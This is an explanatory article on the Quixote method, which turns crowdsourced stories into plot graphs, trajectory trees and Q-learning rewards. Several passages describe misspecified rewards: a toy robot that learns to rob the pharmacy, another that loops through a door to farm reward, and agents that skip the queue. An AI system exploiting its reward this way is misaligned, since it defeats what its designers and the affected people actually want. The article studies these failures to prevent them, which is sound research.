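# Rewarding reinforcement learning agents for following plots learned from human stories: the Quixote approach

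## The problem of the efficient thief, and the idea of learning from stories

Quixote is a method for training artificial agents to carry out everyday tasks the way people ordinarily do. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published it in 2016. The method turns a set of short stories about one task, such as fetching a prescription, into a reward function, a rule that scores each of the agent's actions so that it can learn by trial and error which behaviour earns high scores. Riedl and Harrison offered it as a contribution to value alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue only goals beneficial to humans, and as a way for people who cannot program to create video game characters.

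Most readers met the method through an example in Georgia Tech's press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), in which a robot has to pick up someone's prescription as quickly as possible. It could rob the pharmacy, or it could wait in line and deal politely with the pharmacist. If only speed and cost count, the robot learns to rob, because that is the fastest and cheapest way to get the medicine. Under Quixote, it learns to wait patiently and pay because it earns rewards for doing so. Riedl told Vice, in *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, that the machine does harm because it does not understand what harm is. Much of what worried him was less serious than robbery. On the radio programme Science Friday, in *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), he talked about robots that cut in line or insult people unintentionally while trying to "super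 optimize".

### How an agent learns to steal

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, use the standard formal description, a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the set of possible states. A state describes the environment at one moment: where the robot is, say, and what it is carrying.
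- A, the set of actions the agent can take.
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes a certain action in a certain state.
- R, the reward function, which assigns a number to each pair of state and action.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for a policy, a rule π that picks an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

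Harrison and Riedl's agents search for that policy by Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins devised in the late 1980s. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each action the agent sees the reward r and the new state s′, and corrects the entry:

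Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate (the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the old estimate at each update. Early in training the agent picks many actions at random, since it cannot learn the value of actions it never tries. Later it mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value.

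In an invented version of the pharmacy example, the thief's route has three actions: enter the pharmacy, take the medicine, walk home. The customer's route has seven: enter the bank, wait for the teller, withdraw money, enter the pharmacy, wait in line, pay, walk home. Getting home with the medicine earns 1 and every other action earns 0. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every Q-value start at 0. The first time the robot happens to complete the theft, only walking home with the medicine gains value, rising from 0 to 0.5. On the second theft, taking the medicine gains value because the best action after it is now worth 0.5. Its value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. On the third, entering the pharmacy gains some value too. After many repetitions the three actions settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Following the whole customer's route is worth only 0.9⁶, about 0.53, so the robot steals.

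Without discounting (γ = 1) or a penalty for time, both routes are worth exactly 1, and the robot has no reason to prefer either because the reward depends only on the result. But people who send a robot on an errand want it back soon, so a designer will usually discount later rewards or apply a small penalty per step. Either method favours the shortest route, whatever it involves. Harrison and Riedl expected that in Pharmacy World, the simulated town of their first experiment, an agent rewarded only for fetching the drugs would tend to steal them, because theft takes the fewest actions.

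Penalizing the robot for stealing would work in a world this small, but the shortest remaining route may then go straight past everyone in the line. The designer has to anticipate that too, and whatever the robot does next. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, a position paper from the same month as the press release, Riedl (2016) called it intractable to write out by hand a comprehensive set of values or rewards for any domain as complex as the real world. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a later Georgia Tech project that included Riedl, still starts from the problem of designing rewards when one cares how an agent achieves an effect as well as whether it does.

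### Why stories

Even if nobody can write down all the rules of proper behaviour, a machine might still learn them from stories. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) hypothesise that an AI able to read and understand stories can learn the values tacitly held by the culture that produced them. Someone asked to list the rules of a pharmacy, for example, would probably not think to mention that customers stay on their own side of the counter, but could easily describe a visit with the line, the counter and the payment in the right order. In a passage reproduced in The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?*, Riedl and Harrison write that stories encode shared knowledge, social protocols, examples of proper and improper behaviour, and strategies for coping with adversity. Riedl calls the larger goal machine enculturation,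 which means instilling a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers so that they relate to people more easily and avoid hurting them.

His long-range plan was to give a computer the stories of an entire culture, including films and television, and have it learn the values behind them. He was not very worried about gangsters and antiheroes. He told Science Friday that learning systems pick up what recurs most often, and that antiheroes are a small minority of what a society produces. The 2016 version of Quixote was far more modest and used stories that were closer to procedures, such as one in which John walks to the bank and stands in line for the teller.

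The reason was partly that computers of the time could not follow a novel. But Riedl's position paper contains a deeper reason, which is awkward for the hypothesis. People write for other people and leave out what everyone already knows. A news report about a bank robbery gives the details that made that robbery newsworthy, so a program could read any number of such reports and never learn what most bank robberies have in common. Published stories therefore omit much of the tacit knowledge that the robot in the pharmacy lacks. Riedl saw some ways around this. A tale about an unexpected obstacle lets a reader infer what normally happens, and many children's books spell out a routine such as a trip to the doctor. Researchers can also pay people a small amount to describe a typical case at whatever level of detail the machine needs.

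Quixote's designers chose the last option. Riedl observed that even when the request is this simple, people tend to describe what should happen. Their characters stand in line, are polite and do not steal. The 2016 system relies on this observation about commissioned accounts of ordinary errands, which is much narrower than the claim that a culture's literature contains its values.

A non-programmer could already teach an agent by demonstration, which means performing the task and letting the agent learn from the recording. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, object that a demonstration usually has to be a complete run through the environment in which the agent will act, so the demonstrator must know that environment and how it works. A storyteller does not need to know it at all. Another option was live feedback, where a person praises or corrects the agent as it learns,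 but this can require people to judge situations they find unfamiliar. Harrison told the Atlanta radio station WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that teaching values by either method would take a great deal of demonstration or critique, whereas stories are plentiful. Stories can also include a character's thoughts, which a recording of behaviour does not show.

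Learning from stories also has drawbacks. Because the storyteller does not know the agent's world, a story may include events the agent can't perform, and it will often skip steps that seem too obvious to mention. Two people may describe the same errand in different orders and both be right. Events in a story can also depend on something that happened long before, which fits poorly with the Markov assumption. Much of Quixote is designed to handle these difficulties, beginning with the plot graph, a map of the typical events and their permitted order. Stories in general are also more plentiful than the ones Quixote could use. According to *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), a later paper that used naturally occurring stories instead, the crowdsourced stories of the original work were still expensive.

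The closest relative is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes examples of behaviour and infers the reward function that best explains them. Early versions needed complete examples, but later ones relaxed that requirement, and some could tolerate mistakes. Harrison and Riedl therefore distinguish their approach by its aim rather than by the untidiness of stories. They assume that a set of stories marks out a space of acceptable behaviours, and they want a reward function whose best policy falls somewhere inside that space, even if it doesn't reproduce every story. If some storytellers go to the bank before the doctor and others go afterwards, the agent may take whichever order is shorter in its own town. This seems sensible for an errand, where the storytellers' differences are mostly accidental and nobody needs the robot to copy them.

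In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticised reliance on inverse reinforcement learning to guarantee ethical AI. They argued that social coordination and moral reasoning between people and machines require a system that can represent norms explicitly. They were not criticising Quixote, which falls somewhere between inverse reinforcement learning and explicit norms. Its agent receives only numbers, but those numbers come from a graph of events that a person can read and check.

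### Three papers and two aims

Riedl began the work in 2015, during a public argument over whether to ban some robotics research, and told WABE that he hoped to ease some of the concern. He named it Quixote after Cervantes's hero, who read tales of knights and decided to become one. The lab already had a system, Scheherazade, that learned from crowdsourced stories how the events of a situation typically follow one another. Quixote added a way to turn that knowledge into a reward.

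Three papers introduced the Quixote approach. Riedl and Harrison presented *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* in February 2016 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* lists it with papers on the dangers of powerful optimisers, including *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* and *Quantilizers*. *Towards Learning From Stories*, with the Pharmacy World experiment, appeared at another workshop of the same conference. *Learning From Stories* followed in October at a conference on AI and digital entertainment, and applied the method to Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery.

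The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Office of Naval Research, both American military agencies, paid for the research. Marc Steinberg, the programme manager who oversaw it for the Navy, says in the Office of Naval Research's *Story Time* (2016) that he was interested in how one might explain policies, values or ethics to a robot.

The press welcomed the idea, but often described something more ambitious than the experiments. The World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016) said that fables and folktales can teach machines right from wrong. Vice more accurately described a simulation and some "probably very boring" stories about going to the pharmacy, although in *Towards Learning From Stories* Harrison and Riedl drew up the plot graph by hand and generated the stories from it. The Office of Naval Research announced that the agent had behaved properly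 more than 90 percent of the time over 500,000 simulations, but neither of the two technical papers reports such a rate. They examine the behaviour the agent had learned by the end of training, and in the Robbery World paper 500,000 is the number of training episodes. In the Georgia Tech release, Riedl more carefully described the technique as suited to robots with a limited purpose and as a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning.

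The papers also give the method different purposes. Riedl and Harrison's ethics paper is about human values and preventing harm, while the two technical papers aim at believable behaviour. *Learning From Stories* opens with the enemies, companions and background characters of video games. The two aims are hard to tell apart in the pharmacy example, since paying for medicine is both decent and what any reader would expect. They differ in Robbery World, where the stories guide John, the bank robber, and training succeeds when he robs the bank the way the storytellers thought a robbery would go.

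## How a plot graph is learned from many short stories

Scheherazade had produced a graph of a typical bank robbery from 60 short stories before anyone trained an agent to carry one out. Boyang Li built the system at Georgia Tech, with Riedl as his doctoral adviser, so that a computer could generate and understand stories about everyday situations.

The idea goes back to the script, the name Roger Schank and Robert Abelson gave in the 1970s to knowledge of how a familiar situation, such as a restaurant meal, usually unfolds. For decades researchers wrote such knowledge by hand. *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) mentions a simple model of restaurant behaviour with 87 rules and a game about a school prom with more than 5,000. Regneri, Koller and Pinkal had already collected descriptions of the same activity from volunteers on the internet and used a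 program to line them up step by step, which produced one fixed order of events. In *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, Li (2015) wanted a structure that allows alternatives and leaves the order open where people differ.

### What a plot graph contains

Li defines a plot graph as five sets:

- E, the plot events.
- P, the precedence relations, which are ordered pairs of events. If (a, b) is in P, then a comes before b.
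- M, the mutual exclusion relations. If (a, b) is in M, no plot contains both a and b.
- O, the optional events, which a plot may skip.
- C, the conditional events, each of which can happen only if a particular optional event has not.

The precedence relations must not form a loop, since an event in a loop would have to come before itself.

An invented pharmacy graph is small enough to write out in full. It has six events: enter, queue, hand over the prescription, pay by cash, pay by card, leave. Entering comes before queueing, and both come before handing over the prescription. That comes before either payment, and either payment comes before leaving. Cash and card exclude each other, queueing is optional, and C is empty. The graph allows four plots:

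1. enter, queue, hand over prescription, pay by cash, leave
2. enter, queue, hand over prescription, pay by card, leave
3. enter, hand over prescription, pay by cash, leave
4. enter, hand over prescription, pay by card, leave

In a plot graph, an event can happen only after all the events directly before it, except optional ones and those that a mutual exclusion has removed. In a flow chart, which looks similar, two arrows into "leave" would mean that the customer can get there by either route. In the plot graph, a customer who pays by card can leave because paying by card removes paying with cash from the graph. Without that exclusion, he would have to pay twice. A skipped optional event can't happen later, so a customer who has handed over the prescription can no longer join the queue.

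### From sentences to plot events

Li recruited storytellers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Li gave them a short description of a situation and names for the characters, such as John for the robber and Sally for the bank teller in the robbery. They had to tell the story from beginning to end in the past tense, with one activity and one verb per sentence and no pronouns, conditionals or compound sentences. These rules made the stories much easier for the program to process. For instance, without pronouns, it didn't have to work out who "he" was. Li corrected small slips by hand and rejected stories that broke too many of the rules.

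The 60 robbery stories average just under 12 sentences. In one, John pulls out a gun and asks for money, Sally starts to cry, and the police take him away. In another, he hands her a note and shows her a gun, she fills a bag and triggers a silent alarm, and he thanks her and leaves.

Scheherazade starts without a list of possible events, so it finds them by grouping sentences that mean roughly the same. A parser first breaks each sentence into grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The program compares relations of the same type by how close their words are in WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. It pairs the relations of two sentences to give the highest total similarity, with more weight on words near the grammatical core of the sentence. Two sentences also score higher if they come at a similar point in their stories. This helps separate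 similar events, such as waiting in line for tickets and later for popcorn at the cinema.

A clustering algorithm called OPTICS then visits the sentences one at a time, always choosing the one easiest to reach from those already visited. A run of short steps indicates a cluster, and a long jump marks its end. Each cluster becomes a plot event, and the program discards sentences that fit no cluster. For the robbery graph, a cluster needed at least four sentences.

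Li sorted the sentences by hand to check the program's clusters. He found 44 robbery events, and 160 sentences (nearly 23 percent) that belonged to none of them. Compared with his sorting, the program's robbery clusters had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.59, meaning that most of the links it made between sentences were right, but it missed about two in five of the links it should have made. Their purity, the share of sentences that belonged with the majority of their cluster, was 72 percent. Across nine situations, precision ranged from 0.63 for making coffee to 0.91 for a date at the cinema.

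In a preliminary trial, crowd workers removed misplaced sentences from the robbery clusters and added missing ones, which raised purity to about 90 percent, roughly the level at which people agree with one another. Li and his co-workers built their published graphs from clusters of about this quality or better. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012), in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, corrected the robbery clusters by hand, and Li sorted the clusters for his cinema graphs himself. The accuracy of these graphs therefore shows how well the program orders events after a person has checked that the events are right.

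### Order, alternatives and optional events

For any two events a and b, the program counts the stories that mention both (n) and those in which a comes first (k). If the order were a matter of chance, each story would be like the toss of a coin. Li's measure of confidence that a comes before b is

confidence(a, b) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from 1 to k − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i stories out of n. This is very nearly the probability that n fair coins would show fewer than k heads. The program accepts the relation if the confidence exceeds a threshold, which Li set at 0.75 for the robbery graph in his thesis. If a comes first in three stories out of four, the confidence is only 0.63 and the relation fails. Thirty out of forty is the same proportion, but the confidence is 0.999. When neither order passes, the graph leaves the two events unordered and a plot may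 have them either way round.

One threshold rarely suits a whole graph, so Li tried two refinements. The first starts with a high threshold, then restores some of the rejected relations. The program compares the distance between two events in the graph with their average distance in the stories. If two events are usually five steps apart in the stories but only two in the graph, a relation is probably missing, and the program adds a weaker one if this reduces the overall mismatch and creates no loop. The second refinement uses a lower threshold and keeps the most confident set of relations that contains no loop. It produces stricter graphs with less variety.

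Alternatives such as cash and card come from a different statistic, mutual information. It measures how much the presence or absence of one event in a story reveals about the presence or absence of the other:

MI(a, b) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here x is 1 if a story mentions a and 0 if it doesn't, y does the same for b, and the sum runs over all four combinations. If the events are independent, the result is zero. Events that always appear together also score highly, so Li also requires the two terms for stories with only one of the events to add up to more than zero. Suppose half the storytellers in the toy pharmacy example pay by cash and the other half by card. With natural logarithms, the mutual information is 0.69, far above the threshold of 0.05 that Li used for the robbery. In the robbery graph, the same test separates pulling out a gun from handing over a note.

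The test detects that two events tend not to occur in the same story, but the resulting graph forbids any plot that contains both. Two events that each appear in 30 of 60 stories would pass the test even if ten stories contained both, and the graph would then rule out plots like those ten. Li and colleagues noticed that their robbery graph had an overly strict exclusion between John demanding money and Sally giving him the bag.

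Optional events resolve a contradiction between ordering and exclusion relations. If a must come before b but also excludes b, then b can never happen, because it has to wait for a and a rules it out. Unless another route leads to b, the program makes a optional and b conditional on a not happening. In the robbery graph, "Sally greets John" is optional. If John pulls out his gun before she has greeted him, the greeting is removed from the graph.

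An event is not optional just because many storytellers leave it out. Calling the queue in the toy pharmacy optional is therefore a simplification that uses the everyday sense of the word, since there may be no line.

### How accurate the graphs were

Li tested the learned order directly only for the cinema date. He asked 144 crowd workers which of two events was more likely to come first, and let them answer that they couldn't tell. In some pairs, one event came directly before the other in the graph, and the rest were unordered. The workers agreed with the first method's graph on 53 percent of pairs and with the second's on 57 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent. For neighbouring events, agreement with both graphs was 70 percent overall and complete wherever the workers were unanimous. For unordered pairs, it was only 28 and 34 percent. So people mostly agree when the graph puts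 one event directly before another, but they also prefer an order for many pairs that the graph leaves unordered. Li points out that the likelier order need not be the only possible one. For example, people can buy popcorn before or after showing their tickets.

For the robbery, Li tested the graph indirectly by asking people to add, delete or move events in plots until the plots were coherent. Some plots came from the graph, some were the original human stories, and some were random sequences of the same events.

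| Average edits per story | Human stories | Plots from the graph | Random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events added | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Events deleted | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| Events moved | 0.57 | 4.88 | 14.67 |

*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, the 2013 paper on Scheherazade's story generator, describes the output as "comparable in quality to simple stories authored by untrained humans". The evidence supports this for the choice of events, but much less for their order. The generated plots were almost twice as long as the human stories, and even after Li adjusted for length, editors moved about five times as many events in them. About a third of these moves produced an order the graph also allows. The others broke a precedence relation, so the graph may be too strict in places, although Li suspects that some editors were following their own taste. Editors often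 moved "John gets in car" from the end to the beginning. Either place is reasonable for a robber who drives both ways, but a plot graph can't contain the same event twice.

Almost two-thirds of the deletions involved either waiting in line, which only 6 of the 60 storytellers had mentioned, or opening the bank door, which only 9 had mentioned. The graph pools events from all the stories, but its five sets don't record how many people mentioned each one.

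Pooling also creates a huge number of plots, almost none of which any storyteller described. The 2012 robbery graph, with 31 events, allows at least 149,148 plots, and Purdy and Riedl, in *Reading Between the Lines*, give a figure of more than 30 million for a 34-event version.

### What the graph leaves out

Neither of the published robbery graphs includes the robber thanking Sally. The method can drop a rare event because there are too few similar sentences to form a cluster, or too few stories to establish the event's order relative to the others. Li and Riedl (2015), in *Scheherazade*, therefore restrict the method to topics on which a crowd can broadly agree about the main events. Losing the robber's thanks does little harm. But if only one storyteller had a customer give up his place in line to someone who was ill, the program would discard that too, because its only measure of an event's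 importance is how often people mention it.

A plot graph includes a character's feeling only when enough storytellers describe it in a separate sentence, and the feeling is then an event like any other. "Sally is scared" is one of the robbery events. In a sample run that Li and colleagues describe, it becomes possible as soon as John reaches the counter, before he has shown a gun or spoken. No relation in the graph connects her fear with the gun.

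Causes are missing partly because storytellers leave out the obvious ones. In early trials with restaurant stories, people tended to write that a customer found a table or that he sat down, but not both. Li added this example to the instructions, with limited effect. Such omissions could also cause the test for mutual exclusion to wrongly classify two events as alternatives because they rarely appear in the same story.

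In *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, Li and colleagues suggest that the order of events can often be used in place of causal information. Storytellers avoid irrelevant events, so earlier events probably matter to what follows. This is plausible for many pairs of events, but it doesn't explain why one has to come first. In the toy pharmacy, a customer enters before handing over the prescription because he can't reach the counter otherwise. He hands it over before paying because the pharmacist has to check it, and he queues before paying because he is considerate of other people. All three relations have the same form in the graph, so a program that reads it can't tell which are physically necessary and which are only polite.

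Newer systems keep more of this than the older kind of graph that Quixote inherited. The event graphs in *DREAM* (2026), which uses language models to play fictional characters, include links for what motivated an action and how a character's state of mind changes. A prompt in *CreativeInstruct* (2026) has a language model read all the stories and merge paraphrases into one fixed list of events, a job Scheherazade did with parsing and clustering.

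That graph also cannot mark an event as wrong. Theft is absent from the toy pharmacy only because it is not one of the six events. If enough storytellers had described customers who steal, stealing would be a plot event with the same standing as paying. The robbery graph, for example, includes "John demands money" as a plot event.

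## How the plot graph becomes a reward

A plot graph records which sequences of events are normal, but it contains no numbers, and a Q-learning agent needs a numerical reward after every action. The graph's events also have to be matched to the agent's actions, because each event is a cluster of English sentences, while the agent chooses from a fixed list of moves, such as stepping left or picking something up. Harrison and Riedl built two versions of the conversion from graph to reward, one for Pharmacy World and one for Robbery World. They have the same structure but differ in how they match events to actions and in how much reward they give for each event.

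### Unrolling the graph into a tree

The trajectory tree lists every plot that the graph allows. Its root stands for the moment before anything has happened. Quixote adds a branch for each event that could come first, then a further branch for each event that could come next given everything on the path so far, and continues until nothing more can happen. The toy pharmacy graph from the previous section produces this tree:

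```
start
└─ enter
   ├─ queue
   │  └─ hand over prescription
   │     ├─ pay by cash ── leave
   │     └─ pay by card ── leave
   └─ hand over prescription
      ├─ pay by cash ── leave
      └─ pay by card ── leave
```

There are 12 nodes below the root: one for entering, one for queueing, two for handing over the prescription, two for each of the two ways of paying, and four for leaving. Each path from the root to a final "leave" is one of the four plots. The tree no longer needs the graph's precedence and exclusion relations, because every path through it already satisfies them.

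Six events fill 12 nodes because an event gets a separate node for each sequence of events that can lead to it. The two "hand over prescription" nodes have identical branches below them, but one is for a customer who has queued and the other is for a customer who hasn't. In Pharmacy World, this duplication turns a graph of 13 events into a tree of 827 nodes.

Georgia Tech's press release compares the tree to a Choose-Your-Own-Adventure novel, in which the reader chooses what a character does and turns to the matching page. In Quixote, the agent must also work out how to carry out each choice in its simulated world.

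### Why the agent's state includes its place in the tree

Quixote extends the environment's state s with the node n that the agent last reached, so the full state is the pair (s, n). At the start of a run, n is the root. When the agent completes an event directly below n, that event's node becomes the new n. Any other action leaves n unchanged.

The agent needs this record because the right next step can depend on what has already happened. A robot standing at the pharmacy counter with the prescription in its hand may have waited its turn or skipped the line, but its position and possessions are the same in both cases. Including the node makes these two different states with separate Q-values, so the agent can learn a different action for each. Because the enlarged state holds the relevant history, the process stays Markovian and Q-learning can still be used.

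The record also prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Stories often mention events that are easy to repeat, such as entering and leaving a building. Suppose the robot earned 10 points every time it entered or left the pharmacy, and leaving didn't end the errand. Two trips in and out would earn 40 points, as much as the toy graph's longest plots earn in total (see the reward values below). The robot could keep earning points this way forever without getting any medicine.

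Discounting would make the value of this loop finite, but the loop would still be attractive. If γ is 0.9 and every step through the door earns 10 points, the endless loop is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. The five events of a plot with a queue, performed back to back, are worth about 33. The tree solves the problem because the agent moves to the "enter" node the first time it enters. The only events below that node are queueing and handing over the prescription, so the agent now loses a point each time it goes out or comes back in.

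The agent can gain reward by looping because getting through the pharmacy door, which is only a means, is rewarded as if it were good in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a theorem about a related mistake, using a simple model in which people judge a state partly by what it makes possible later. An algorithm that tries to infer a reward from their choices learns a mixture of what they want and what is useful for getting it, and even a slight mixture can make the resulting agent severely misaligned. Quixote rewards means deliberately, to make the agent go through the customary steps, and guards against loops by rewarding each step only once per run.

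That safeguard is sometimes too strict. Since no plot repeats an event, a customer who has to fetch his wallet from the car earns no reward for coming back in, even though doing so is sensible.

The agent must also learn separate Q-values at each node. The toy graph has 13 nodes, including the root, so the table can be up to 13 times as large. Harrison and Riedl accept the longer training because it happens offline and should be needed only once per environment.

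### Matching events to actions

So far the tree contains only events from stories. Action correspondence links them to what the agent can do.

For Pharmacy World, Harrison and Riedl made the links by hand, assuming that every event in the graph referred to some state or action in the simulation. Most events corresponded directly to an action. But the agent can't choose whether it gets a prescription. It can only ask for an examination, which fails a quarter of the time, so Harrison and Riedl linked the graph's events for getting and failing to get a prescription to the examination's two possible outcomes.

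The Robbery World version makes the links automatically, using short English labels for the actions. It relies on word2vec, a technique that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Word2vec represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Quixote adds up the vectors of all the words in a sentence to get a single vector for the sentence, and does the same for each action label. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between an event and an action is the average over all the sentences in the event's cluster:

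sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A), summed over the sentences e in E

Here E is the event, n is the number of sentences in its cluster and A is the vector of the action's label. If the cluster for paying by cash has three sentences, and their cosines with the label "give cash to pharmacist" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the similarity is 0.8.

An action matches an event if their similarity is above a threshold, which Harrison and Riedl set at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 in different experiments. Several actions can match one event, and any of them will complete it. One action can also match several events. Lowering the threshold lets in more false matches but rejects fewer true ones. The Robbery World experiments show how both kinds of error affect the agent's behaviour.

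The formula adds up word vectors without regard to word order, so "Sally gives John the money" and "John gives Sally the money" have exactly the same vector. Robbery World lets characters give items to one another in either direction. If the labels follow the pattern of these sentences, an event in which Sally hands over the money will match both actions equally well, and no threshold can separate them. Opposites are also likely to cause errors. People use "enter" and "leave" in similar contexts, so word2vec tends to give them similar vectors.

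Some events match no action in the agent's environment. Quixote deletes these from every plot before it builds the tree, because the agent could otherwise never get past them. For instance, if the toy environment had no action for handing over a prescription, an agent that reached that point in the tree could not continue to the payment below it.

Deletion keeps the rest of the plot usable, but it can remove behaviour that the stories were supposed to teach. Suppose the programmer of the toy pharmacy didn't include an action for waiting in line. Quixote deletes that event, even if every storyteller mentioned it. Only two different plots remain, and the tree shrinks from 12 nodes to 6. The agent can now earn every available story reward while walking past the other customers. The same thing happens if the action exists but its label uses words too different from the storytellers' words.

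### How much each event is worth

In both versions, an action earns a story reward if it completes an event directly below the agent's current node. Every other action earns −1, whether it is a step towards the counter or a theft.

The Pharmacy World version starts from a base reward of 10 and multiplies it by the event's importance:

story reward = 10 × (plots that contain the event / all plots)

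Harrison and Riedl reason that the events that matter most to the outcome will appear in the most stories. The stories in question were the 213 that their hand-drawn graph generated. In the toy pharmacy, the same calculation over four plots gives these values:

| Event | Plots that contain it | Story reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 4 of 4 | 10 |
| Queue | 2 of 4 | 5 |
| Hand over prescription | 4 of 4 | 10 |
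| Pay by cash | 2 of 4 | 5 |
| Pay by card | 2 of 4 | 5 |
| Leave | 4 of 4 | 10 |

A customer who queues and pays by cash earns 10 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 10, or 40. One who pays by cash without queueing earns 10 + 10 + 5 + 10, or 35. Paying by card gives the same totals. These totals exclude the −1 for each step of walking or waiting, which also affects the agent's choice of route.

The share of plots is a questionable measure of importance, because the reward for a necessary step shrinks as the number of ways to do it grows. Every customer in the toy graph pays, but paying earns only half as much as walking through the door because there are two ways to pay. If the graph also allowed payment by phone, each method would appear in a third of the plots and its reward would fall to 3.3.

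The share of plots also doesn't reflect how many people mentioned an event. As long as queueing is in the graph as an optional event, it earns 5 points in the toy pharmacy whether nine in ten storytellers described it or one in ten did. Weighting events by their share of the original stories instead would make waiting in line worth 1 point at a base of 10 in the robbery stories, where 6 of 60 people mentioned it. That would be closer to Harrison and Riedl's reasoning, but it would also reduce the reward for anything storytellers consider too obvious to mention.

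The Robbery World version drops the measure of importance. It uses a base of 2 and multiplies it by the similarity between the event and the action:

story reward = 2 × sim(E, A)

If giving cash to the pharmacist has a similarity of 0.8 to the event "pay by cash", it earns 1.6 points. The weight now measures how closely the action matches the words of the stories, so when several actions could complete the same event, the agent earns most for the one with the closest label. With a threshold of 0.7, every story reward lies between 1.4 and 2, so an event that appears in every plot is worth about as much as one that appears in very few.

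In Robbery World, Harrison and Riedl give the story reward whenever any character advances the plot, whether it is John, Sally or the police. A single policy chooses the actions of all of them, and the tree has no labels for heroes or villains. In Georgia Tech's press release, the system earns the reward by acting like the protagonist of a story and not "randomly or like the antagonist", which doesn't fit the formulas.

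Harrison and Riedl chose the base values of 10 and 2 by trial and error. They knew of no definitive way to set them, since an agent's behaviour is highly sensitive to its environment, and they left an automatic method to future work. This somewhat weakens the claim that people who can't program can train agents with Quixote. They can supply the stories, but someone with technical knowledge still has to label the actions, pick a threshold and find a base reward that works.

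### Learning the steps between events

Even when every event matches an action, the story leaves gaps between them. A storyteller writes that John entered the pharmacy and handed over his prescription, without saying how many steps it is to the counter. Deleting unmatched events creates more gaps. Q-learning fills them because actions that bring the agent closer to a story reward gain value, even though they carry a one-point penalty.

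Suppose the robot has queued and is now three squares from the counter. It uses the Pharmacy World rewards with γ = 1, and once at the counter it can pay and leave without further walking. Handing over the prescription there is worth 25 points: 10 for the event itself, 5 for the later payment and 10 for leaving. Each step has a reward of −1, so the most the robot can earn is 24 points from one square away, 23 from two and 22 from three. Each step towards the counter leads to a state with a higher value, so the robot walks there by the shortest route without anyone having to describe that route in a story or program it.

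Harrison and Riedl describe this as solving a series of simple problems instead of one complex one. After each event, the agent only has to find the best way to one of the next events in the tree. The problems are not completely separate, though. The 25 points in the example include rewards for events that come after the prescription, and Q-learning passes the value of those rewards back through the whole tree. The agent may therefore take a longer route to one event if the branch after it leads to more reward.

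The agent has to explore to discover any of this. Harrison and Riedl started ε, the probability of a random action, at 0.8 and lowered it slowly over 200,000 training episodes in Pharmacy World and 500,000 in Robbery World. The learning rate α was 0.5 in both. The discount factor γ was 1 in Pharmacy World and 0.9 in Robbery World.

The pseudocode below follows the Robbery World version. In the Pharmacy World version, a person does the matching in step 3, no events need deleting, and the story reward in step 6 is b times the share of plots that contain the event. Harrison and Riedl don't specify where the agent moves if one action matches two of the next events, so the pseudocode assumes it moves to the closer match.

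```
INPUT:  stories about one task
        an environment whose actions have English labels
        similarity threshold t, base reward b
        learning rate α, discount factor γ, number of episodes N

1. Learn the plot graph from the stories with Scheherazade.

2. List every plot that the graph allows.

3. For each event E and each action A:
       sim(E, A) ← average cosine between the label of A
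                   and the sentences of E
       A matches E if sim(E, A) > t

4. Delete from every plot the events that no action matches.
   Keep one copy of any plots that are now identical.

5. Build the trajectory tree. For each plot:
       start at the root
       for each event in the plot, in order:
           if the current node has no child for the event, add one
           move to that child

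6. Train the agent.
   Set Q(s, n, a) to 0 for every state s, node n and action a.
   Set ε to 0.8.
   Repeat N times:
       s ← starting state of the environment
       n ← root of the tree
       Until the episode ends:
           with probability ε, choose a random action a
           otherwise choose the a with the highest Q(s, n, a)
           take action a and observe the new state s′

           if a matches the event of at least one child of n:
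               n′ ← the child whose event E is most similar to a
               r  ← b × sim(E, a)
           otherwise:
               n′ ← n
               r  ← −1

Q(s, n, a) ← Q(s, n, a)
                        + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, n′, a′) − Q(s, n, a) ]
               (the maximum is over actions a′,
                and is 0 if the episode has ended)
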